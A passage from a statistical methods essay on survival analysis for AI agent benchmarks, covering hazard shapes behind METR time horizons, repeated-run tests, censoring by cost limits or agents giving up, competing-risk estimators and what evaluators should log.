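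The pooled shape is a lower limit because averaging over difficulty can only flatten the curve. At long task lengths, most successes come from tasks with low frailty, so the average success rate falls more slowly than the rate for a typical task.

METR's curve is 1/(1 + (t/h)^a), where h is the 50% horizon and a sets the steepness. It has the same ambiguity, since any k of at least a can produce it. With a = 1 and h = 1, it is the curve 1/(1 + t) from the gamma example, where every hazard was constant. A steepness above 1, which would imply a rising hazard in this model, occurs when the 80% horizon is more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is almost exactly on that boundary, with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes.

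### What a second run adds

In Zhao's model, repeated runs reveal k. If two runs of a task are independent, the chance that both succeed is:

p² = exp(−2Z(t/s)^k) = exp(−Z(2^(1/k) × t/s)^k)

The right-hand side is the chance of succeeding once on a task that is 2^(1/k) times as long and has the same frailty. Averaging over tasks gives the shift identity:

chance that two runs both succeed at length t = chance that one run succeeds at length 2^(1/k) × t

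With a constant hazard, k = 1, so succeeding on two one-hour tasks is as likely as succeeding on one two-hour task. If k = 2, succeeding on two one-hour tasks is as likely as succeeding on one 85-minute task.

Suppose METR's curve has a = 0.8. At the 50% horizon, a single run succeeds half the time whatever the value of k, but the chance of two successes varies:

| Hazard within a task | k | Both runs succeed |
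|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0.8 | 33% |
| Constant | 1 | 36% |
| Rising | 2 | 43% |

k is larger when runs agree more. If an agent either always or never solves each task, all the variation in success at a given length comes from differences between tasks, and the success rate for tasks with the same frailty must drop abruptly as length increases.

Zhao cites an analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría that applies the same idea to four runs. The task length at which there is a 50% chance that all four runs succeed was 2.33 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon in one METR release and 2.39 times shorter in the other. In Zhao's model this ratio is 4^(1/k), so k is about 1.6, which corresponds to a rising hazard.

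The identity depends on several assumptions:

- **Runs of a task are independent.** A shared fault in a batch of runs would make them agree more often and raise the estimate of k.
- **Difficulty has the same distribution at every length.** Long tasks must not be easier or harder per minute than short ones.
- **The choice of tasks to repeat is unrelated to the results.** If evaluators rerun hard, long tasks more often, the estimate can be biased.
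- **The recorded human times are accurate.** Ordinary measurement error makes k look smaller.

The Weibull form is less important, because Zhao showed that if the average hazard since the start of a task never rises with length, the shift is at least a doubling at every length, whatever the hazard's exact form. An estimated shift clearly below a doubling is therefore evidence of a rising hazard, although Zhao's estimator still assumes that METR's curve describes single runs correctly.

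### The first 24 steps of a longer task

Interpreting k as the shape of the hazard within a task also requires what Zhao calls the prefix assumption, that the first steps of a long task are as hard as they would be if they made up the whole task.

Suppose a model completes 90% of 24-step tasks and 60% of 48-step tasks. If 90% of the long runs are still correct at step 24, a tenth fail in the first half and a third of the rest fail in the second, so the hazard rises. But the longer task may be harder from the start. If only 75% of the long runs are correct at step 24, a quarter fail in the first half and a fifth of the rest fail in the second, so the hazard falls. The final results are the same in both cases. Zhao proved that, as long as success rates fall with length on every task, no analysis of final results can detect a violation of the prefix assumption.

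Recording intermediate results makes this testable. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chains of simple arithmetic in which each answer feeds into the next step. The prompt listed the numbers for every step. The 24-step version of each chain was the first half of the 48-step version. The model ran each version of 100 chains eight times.

The model got all of the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when the task ended there, and in 573 of 800 (72%) when it continued to step 48. The difference was 15.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 10.7 to 20.1 from resampling whole chains. The model did better on the short version of 65 chains, worse on 17 and equally well on 18. A sign-flip test across chains gave p < 0.0001. In later experiments with new chains, the difference was between 9.5 and 14.0 points.

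In one of those experiments, the effect was concentrated at the end of the shorter task. Of the runs that were still correct after step 18, 13.4% made an error in steps 19 to 24 when the task continued to step 48, compared with 1.8% when it ended at step 24.

Most of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Zhao separated the causes by giving the model the long lists but asking for only the first 24 answers. Lengthening the lists lowered accuracy by 11.5 points (interval 7.9 to 15.1), although it added only 144 tokens to the prompt. Asking for 48 answers instead of 24 lowered accuracy by a further 1.3 points, which could easily be due to chance. The longer lists also led the model to write more, so the experiment can't show whether the model had trouble finding the right number or lost track during a longer chain of reasoning.

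The effect was larger in a second model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which Zhao tested at 48 and 96 steps because 24 were too easy. The model got the first 48 steps right 31.5 percentage points more often in the 48-step task than in the 96-step task (interval 26.0 to 36.7). Longer lists accounted for about half of this difference, and asking for more answers also had a clear effect. At 96 steps, 69 of the 800 runs gave no readable answer and counted as failures. Even if all 69 had been correct up to step 48, the difference would have been at least 22.8 points.

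The hazard did rise within the longer runs. If it never rose, a chain's chance of being correct through step 48 would be at least the square of its chance of being correct through step 24. For Qwen3-8B, the average was 49.5 points below that minimum. This comparison uses two checkpoints in the same runs, so it doesn't rely on the prefix assumption. But final results exaggerated the rise. In one experiment, the shift identity gave k = 5.2 when applied to final results at different lengths and 3.6 when applied within runs.

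The prefix assumption failed on these tasks, but they were synthetic arithmetic problems with no tools or environment, so it may still hold for METR's software tasks.

### What METR's repeated runs show

Zhao also applied the shift identity to METR's two data releases. For GPT-5 in the newer one, TH1.1, the estimate of k was 2.2 (95% interval 1.3 to 3.8). The table counts the frontier models whose whole interval was above 1, which would indicate a rising hazard:

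| Runs and tasks included | TH1.0 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

No model in the main analyses had an interval entirely below 1, so the repeated runs don't support the claim that hazards fall within tasks. But many intervals include 1, so the runs don't rule it out for every model.

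The evidence for a rising hazard is weaker. It disappears in TH1.1 when the analysis excludes tasks whose human times are only estimates. Correlated runs could also explain the TH1.0 result, because the earlier check for batch effects was too imprecise to rule out a correlation large enough to bring k down to 1. Zhao also did not correct for testing many models and many versions of the analysis.

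Even a secure shape estimate above 1 would have two possible explanations. Agents might make more errors as they get further into a task, for example because earlier mistakes compound. Or longer tasks might be harder from the start, perhaps because they have more files and longer instructions. METR's data record only whether each run succeeded in the end, which isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. A concurrent anonymous paper, which Zhao describes, also found shapes above 1 after allowing for differences in difficulty, and it has the same limitation.

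Better data would not be hard to collect. Evaluators who already repeat runs on a benchmark could also record whether each run is still correct at a checkpoint chosen in advance, and include short and long versions of some tasks with the same opening steps. Comparing the two versions task by task would test the prefix assumption directly, and comparing checkpoints within the long runs would show whether errors become more frequent as the agent works.

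## When stopping a run is related to its chance of success

Kaplan-Meier curves and hazard models estimate what would have happened after an unfinished run stopped by looking at the runs that continued. This is valid only under independent censoring. Jackson, White and colleagues (2014), in *Relaxing the independent censoring assumption in the Cox proportional hazards model*, state the condition in terms of the hazard, which must be the same at each time whether or not we restrict attention to cases that are still uncensored. For attempts, this means:

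chance of success at attempt k for all runs still unsolved = chance of success at attempt k for the runs that make that attempt

The left-hand side includes how runs that stopped early would have done if they had continued. The condition only has to hold among runs with the same predictors. If model A gets three attempts and model B gets ten, the condition can hold for each model separately but fail for a curve that pools them.

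Jackson and colleagues call the assumption untestable, because nobody observes what happens after a run is censored. Evaluators can still judge how plausible it is for each reason for stopping. The table assumes that the clock counts attempts:

| Reason for stopping | Is independent censoring plausible? |
|---|---|
| Same attempt limit for every run | Yes, up to the limit |
| Token or money limit | Usually not, because hard items tend to cost more per attempt |
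| Evaluator halts runs that look hopeless | No |
| Power cut or provider fault | Usually |
| Crash caused by the agent's own actions | Doubtful |
| Time limit | Only if speed is unrelated to difficulty |
| Full context window | Doubtful, as with a token limit |
| Agent gives up or submits a wrong answer | Depends on the question, because the run can no longer succeed |

A common attempt limit is safe because all unsolved runs stop at the same point, so the curve never uses some runs to estimate how others would have continued. If agents have different limits, their curves are comparable up to the lower limit. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) covers RepairAgent, with a limit of 40 iterations, and OpenHands, with a limit of 100, so a comparison of their speed should end at 40 iterations.

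Broad failure categories can hide the differences in the table. *UniACE* (2026) uses a language model to sort failed runs, and one category includes both context overflow and token-related rate limits. A rate limit may only reflect how busy the evaluator's account was, whereas the context window fills faster on items that require more reading. A run can also continue after the window fills. *SHIELDA* (2025) describes models that silently lose the earliest part of the conversation, including instructions. Such a run isn't censored, but its later attempts are made under different conditions.

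### A money limit on an attempt-based curve

Suppose an agent works on 400 easy items, with a 50% chance of success per attempt, and 400 hard items, with a 10% chance. An attempt costs $1 on an easy item and $2 on a hard one, and each run stops when it has spent $4, so easy items get up to four attempts and hard items only up to two.

| Attempt | Share solved with unlimited money | Kaplan-Meier estimate with the $4 limit |
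|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 47% | 47% |
| 3 | 57% | 74% |
| 4 | 64% | 87% |

After attempt 2, only easy items are still running. The Kaplan-Meier method applies their 50% chance of success to all the unsolved items, most of which are hard.

The simplest solution is to count dollars instead of attempts. Every run then has the same limit, and the curve correctly shows that the agent solves 56% of the items for $4 or less each.

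Real agents spend more on tasks they fail. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Success rates were lower on tasks that took more tokens. Models generally used more tokens on the 100 tasks that all of them failed than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was under 0.5 million tokens for GPT-5 but about 2 million for Kimi-K2, so applying the same spending limit to both models could distort their curves by different amounts. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that failed attempts to repair bugs cost 1.3 to 5.4 times as much as successful ones, depending on the agent.

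Drawing separate curves for tasks that humans rated easy and hard would remove only part of the bias. In the SWE-bench data, the rank correlation between those ratings and token use was only 0.32.

When several limits apply, the one that stops most runs can differ between benchmarks and models. *Aegis* (2025) allowed 20 turns and 20,000 tokens per task. Running out of turns or tokens caused 45% of failures on retail tasks, mostly turns, and 83% on customer-management tasks, mostly tokens. In a curve of success against turns, censoring would therefore be mostly harmless for the retail tasks, but the stopping point for the customer-management tasks would depend on how much data a task returned. In *Beyond Token Savings*, GLM often ran out of time on SWE-bench with some context-compression methods, while Devstral often ran out of steps with others.

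Reporting which limits had no effect is useful. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) limited model calls, steps and time for one set of robot tasks, and notes that no episode reached the 90-minute limit. Readers can therefore rule out that limit as a source of bias.

### When the agent gives up

Young, Stensrud and colleagues (2018), in *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings*, define a competing event as one that makes the event of interest impossible. Giving up is a competing event because the agent can't succeed later in the same run. A wrong final answer is also a competing event, unless the evaluator lets the agent try again.

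Suppose an agent may make up to two attempts at each of 100 tasks. It solves 40 at attempt 1 and gives up on 30. It tries the other 30 again and solves 15 of them. Three calculations answer different questions:

| Calculation | Share solved | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Count abandoned tasks as unsolved | 55% | How many tasks does the agent solve when it is free to give up? |
| Kaplan-Meier, with abandoned tasks censored | 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 70% | How many would it solve if it never gave up, assuming abandoned tasks had the same 50% chance at attempt 2 as the others? |
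| Count abandoned tasks as solved | 85% | What is the most it could have solved if it never gave up? |

The 55% is the cumulative incidence of success. It is usually the figure a user needs, because it describes how the agent actually behaves. *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* describes figures like the 70% as probabilities in "an ideal world" without the competing events. Here the 70% is probably too high even for that world, because agents are likely to give up on tasks that are going badly. If the abandoned tasks had only a 10% chance of success at attempt 2, the figure for that world would be 58%.

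Censoring the abandoned tasks can also give an agent a higher score for giving up. Suppose a new prompt leads the agent to abandon 45 tasks after attempt 1 and solve 12 of the remaining 15. The Kaplan-Meier estimate rises from 70% to 88%, although the number of tasks solved falls from 55 to 52.

Evaluators can directly measure success without giving up by disabling the option to give up and running the tasks again, although the change may also affect how the agent works from the start. Medical researchers can't run the equivalent experiment because they can't remove every other cause of death.

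Runs in real evaluations fail for different reasons. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) sorts failed runs into those that ran out of turns, ran out of steps, wrongly declared the task done, abstained, or explicitly gave up. Only the first two kinds are naturally treated as censored. In *WorldBench* (2026), stronger models failed most often by producing wrong output, while the smallest models failed most often by reaching the iteration cap, which accounted for 43% of EuroLLM-9B's failures. Treating every failure as censored would therefore count many of the stronger models' wrong answers as unfinished runs.

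### The Aalen-Johansen estimator

When some runs are also censored, a simple count no longer gives the cumulative incidence. Suppose a power cut stops 10 of the 30 continuing runs before attempt 2, and the agent solves 10 of the other 20. The count is then 50 successes in 100 runs, which treats the interrupted runs as failures.

The Aalen-Johansen estimator corrects for the interruption without assuming that abandoned tasks could still succeed. *Using Quadratic Programming to Reconstruct Data* gives the formula, which for attempts is:

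share solved by attempt k = Σ G(j − 1) × d_j/r_j

The sum runs over attempts 1 to k, and r_j and d_j are defined as in the Kaplan-Meier estimator. G(j − 1) is the share of runs neither solved nor abandoned after attempt j − 1, estimated by the Kaplan-Meier method with both success and abandonment counted as events.

In the example, the first attempt contributes 1 × 40/100 = 0.40. The share of tasks still going is then 0.30, so the second attempt contributes 0.30 × 10/20 = 0.15. The total is 55%, the same as without the power cut. The same method estimates that 30% of tasks are abandoned, which leaves 15% unfinished after two attempts.

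The following function does the calculation for a table with one row per run, where "attempt" is the last attempt made and "reason" is why the run stopped:

```python
def share_solved(runs, limit):
    going, solved = 1.0, 0.0
    for k in range(1, limit + 1):
        at_risk = (runs.attempt >= k).sum()
        if at_risk == 0:
            return solved if going == 0 else float("nan")
        last = runs[runs.attempt == k]
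        solved += going * (last.reason == "solved").sum() / at_risk
        ended = last.reason.isin(["solved", "gave up", "wrong answer"]).sum()
        going *= 1 - ended / at_risk
    return solved
```

As with a Kaplan-Meier curve, resampling whole items gives a standard error that allows for repeated runs.

*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) uses a shortcut for a robot arm that moves objects between bins. It records the success time as infinite if the arm loses an object outside the workspace, and censors the operation if the arm is still working when time runs out. An infinite time keeps the lost object in the at-risk group permanently, so the Kaplan-Meier curve levels off below 100%.

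Keeping abandoned runs in the at-risk group gives the cumulative incidence when all censoring happens at one common time, but otherwise the estimate can be too low. In the power-cut example, the 30 abandoned tasks would stay in the at-risk group while 10 other runs dropped out, and the estimate would be 1 − 0.6 × 40/50 = 52% instead of 55%. Operations in *PhAIL* are censored at different times because the time left for each depends on when the previous one finished, so the paper's curves may somewhat understate success.

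### Worst-case bounds

Even without independent censoring, the data put bounds on the share of tasks the agent would have solved if it had never given up. For the lower bound, we assume that none of the stopped runs would have succeeded, and for the upper bound, that all of them would have succeeded at the next attempt. In the original example, the bounds are 55% and 85%. The gap between them equals the share of stopped runs, here 30 percentage points, and doesn't account for sampling error.

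Bounds are most useful when few runs stopped early. If model B's lower bound is above model A's upper bound, early stopping can't explain B's lead in that sample.

When the bounds are too wide to settle the question, an evaluator can examine assumptions between the two extremes. Jackson and colleagues multiply the hazard by a chosen factor from the moment of censoring. In the example, the continuing tasks had a 50% chance at attempt 2, so the results are:

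| Hazard of abandoned tasks relative to continuing ones | Share solved by attempt 2 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% |
| 1 (independent censoring) | 70% |
| 2 | 85% |

For a Cox model, the method uses the chosen factor to simulate event times for the censored cases, refits the model to each completed dataset and combines the results. The factor can differ between reasons for censoring.

The reason for censoring can suggest which direction to explore. Jackson and colleagues illustrate this with an HIV-prevention trial of 821 women, 165 of whom were censored when they became pregnant. Unprotected sex can lead to both pregnancy and infection, so these women may well have had a higher risk of infection than those who remained. For an agent that gives up, factors below 1 are usually more plausible.

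Evaluators can also estimate the factor by resuming a random sample of the abandoned runs. If they resumed 10 of the 30 and the agent solved two, the estimate would be 55% + 30% × 0.2 = 61%, though ten runs would leave a lot of uncertainty.

### Inverse-probability weights

If recorded information explains why some runs stopped, weighting the runs can correct the curve. Each run that continues gets a weight of one divided by its probability of continuing, so it also represents similar runs that stopped.

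Suppose 60 of 100 coding tasks are unsolved after attempt 1. On 30 of them, some tests pass, and the agent has a 50% chance of succeeding on attempt 2. On the other 30, no tests pass, and the chance is 10%. To save money, the evaluator continues all the runs with passing tests but only a random third of the others.

| | Runs at attempt 2 | Solved at attempt 2 | Hazard | Share solved by attempt 2 |
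|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 30 + 10 = 40 | 15 + 1 = 16 | 40% | 64% |
| Weighted | 30 + 3 × 10 = 60 | 15 + 3 × 1 = 18 | 30% | 58% |

The weighted figure is what we would expect if all 60 runs had continued.

Young and colleagues explain that this approach requires stopping to be unrelated to later success, given the recorded history, and every kind of run to have some chance of continuing. If the evaluator had stopped all the runs with no passing tests, no weights could recover their results. The same problem arises with the $4 limit above, where no hard item gets a third attempt. Small probabilities of continuing also make the estimate noisy. One more success among the ten sampled runs would raise the estimate from 58% to 61%.

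The weights must account for whatever determines when a run stops. *Auto-MD-bench* (2026) describes an AI agent that built a model to predict survival from US health survey data. The survey cycle completely determined when people were censored, but the agent calculated weights that ignored the cycle, and predicted survival in some cycles fell to between 0.1 and 0.3. In an AI evaluation with a token limit, the equivalent mistake would be to give all items the same weights even though some use far more tokens per attempt.

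*A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* recommends checking which recorded characteristics predict censoring and whether they also predict the event. For agents, these characteristics could include the item, tokens used so far, the number of errors and the latest test results.

### Learning measured at checkpoints

An event is interval-censored when the evaluator knows only that it happened between two observations. This is common when researchers test a model at saved checkpoints during training. If the model fails a test at step 2,000 and passes it at step 4,000, it probably learned the skill in between.

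Recording the time as 4,000 overstates the learning time by an average of 1,000 steps if learning is equally likely at any point in the interval. For a model with checkpoints every 500 steps, the average overestimate would be only 250 steps, so it could appear to learn faster just because researchers tested it more often.

If all training runs have the same checkpoints, a discrete-time hazard model can treat each interval as one period. If the checkpoints differ, each run's likelihood should use the probability that the event fell in that run's interval, which is S(2,000) − S(4,000) in this case.

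Researchers can also calculate bounds when they test for a skill only at certain checkpoints. If 6 of 20 training runs have the skill at step 2,000 and 14 have it at step 4,000, between 30% and 70% had it by step 3,000. This assumes that models keep a skill once they learn it and that the test is reliable. If a model can pass by luck or forget what it learned, researchers should test each checkpoint several times and report the success rate at each one.

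### Stopping times chosen by lottery

Evaluators can make independent censoring true for their own stopping decisions by randomising them. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, from November 2026, does this while predicting how many interactions an agent will need. Before each task, its method, PROBE, announces an upper bound that should hold for a chosen share of tasks, such as 90%. It then works as follows:

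1. Choose a probability of observing the task, based only on information available beforehand and the remaining budget.
2. Draw at random whether to observe it. If so, run the agent until it finishes or reaches the bound. Otherwise, don't run it.
3. If the agent reaches the bound without finishing, count a miss, weighted by one over the probability of observation.
4. Raise later bounds after misses and lower them after tasks that finish in time.

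If the probability was 1/4, for example, an observed miss counts as four. The random draw can't depend on how long the task would have taken, so independent censoring holds by design. PROBE also uses predicted misses to make the estimates less noisy, with a correction that averages to zero and so adds no bias.

The software-engineering test used logs of agents working on GitHub issues. It had ten repetitions of 1,000 tasks, a target of 90% and an average budget of 15 interactions per task:

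| Method | Tasks within the bound | Average bound |
|---|---|---|
| PROBE | 89.5% | 113 |
| Weighted baseline, with a penalty for skipped tasks | 97.4% | 258 |
| Weighted baseline, without the penalty | 84.2% | 85 |
| Uncalibrated predictions | 81.7% | 80 |

PROBE came closest to the target, and its bounds were less than half as long as the main baseline's. The baseline's bounds were long partly because it counted every skipped task as an extra miss. Without this penalty, its bounds were short but held for too few tasks.

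The study defined "time-to-success" in this dataset as the number of entries in the log, whether or not the agent had fixed the bug, so a failed run that ended after 20 entries counted as an event at 20. The results, including the bound of 113, therefore describe how long runs lasted, not how soon the agents succeeded. If the agent would fail more than 10% of the tasks however long it ran, no finite bound on the time to success could hold for 90% of them.

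The test does show that random stopping can work with a small budget. A simpler version for a success curve would draw each run's attempt limit at random, for example three attempts for two thirds of the runs and ten for the rest. The Kaplan-Meier curve would be valid up to attempt 10, though less precise after attempt 3. Runs in which the agent gives up or crashes would still need separate treatment.

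### Excluding invalid steps

The time limit in *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* causes no problem, because all agents that keep waiting stop at the same horizon. Its handling of invalid replies requires a stronger assumption. At each step, an agent had to reply with exactly "I wait" or "I eat the marshmallow". The study flagged any other reply as invalid and excluded invalid steps under rules set in advance.

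This exclusion assumes that an agent with an invalid reply was as likely to eat at that step as a comparable agent with a valid one. That could be false. When the choice between eating and waiting is close, an agent might write a longer answer that breaks the format, so the exclusion would remove some of the steps where the agent was most likely to eat.

Only 15 of the 19,200 runs were invalid, so the overall rate at which agents ate the marshmallow, 24.1%, would hardly change if all 15 had eaten or all 15 had waited. The rate for a single experimental condition could change more. Each of the 64 combinations had about 300 runs, so if all 15 invalid runs were in one combination, they would be 5% of its data. The study doesn't report how many steps were invalid within otherwise valid runs.

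Separately, its median time to eating of 14.8 steps cannot be the median for all agents. Since 75.9% of them never ate, the survival curve stayed above one half, and the overall median lies beyond the horizon.

Excluding invalid steps would be riskier in evaluations with more formatting errors. Weaker models in *WorldBench* produced more malformed actions, so exclusion would remove more of their failures. An invalid step can also affect the steps after it, and excluding it from the analysis doesn't remove that effect. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) inserted invalid actions and their error messages into agents' histories in ALFWorld, the simulated household. This reduced later success by 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points more than inserting neutral text of the same length did.

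In time-to-success analyses, it is usually better to count an invalid action as a failed step, since it used part of the budget. Evaluators who exclude such steps should also report the results with them included.

### What to log

Evaluators can choose among these methods later only if the log contains enough detail. For every run, it should record:

- whether the run succeeded, and the last attempt or step it completed
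- the specific reason for stopping, with separate codes for each type of limit, outside faults, crashes caused by the agent, halts by the evaluator, giving up and wrong final answers
- attempts, steps, tokens, cost and working time at the moment of stopping
- all the limits in force, and whether the agent could see them
- the rule behind any halt by the evaluator, the information it used and, if the halt was random, its probability
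- the position of each invalid output and what the software did about it
- the point at which the context window first lost content
- for skills tested during training, the last checkpoint that failed and the first that passed
- a saved state, where possible, so that evaluators can resume a random sample of stopped runs
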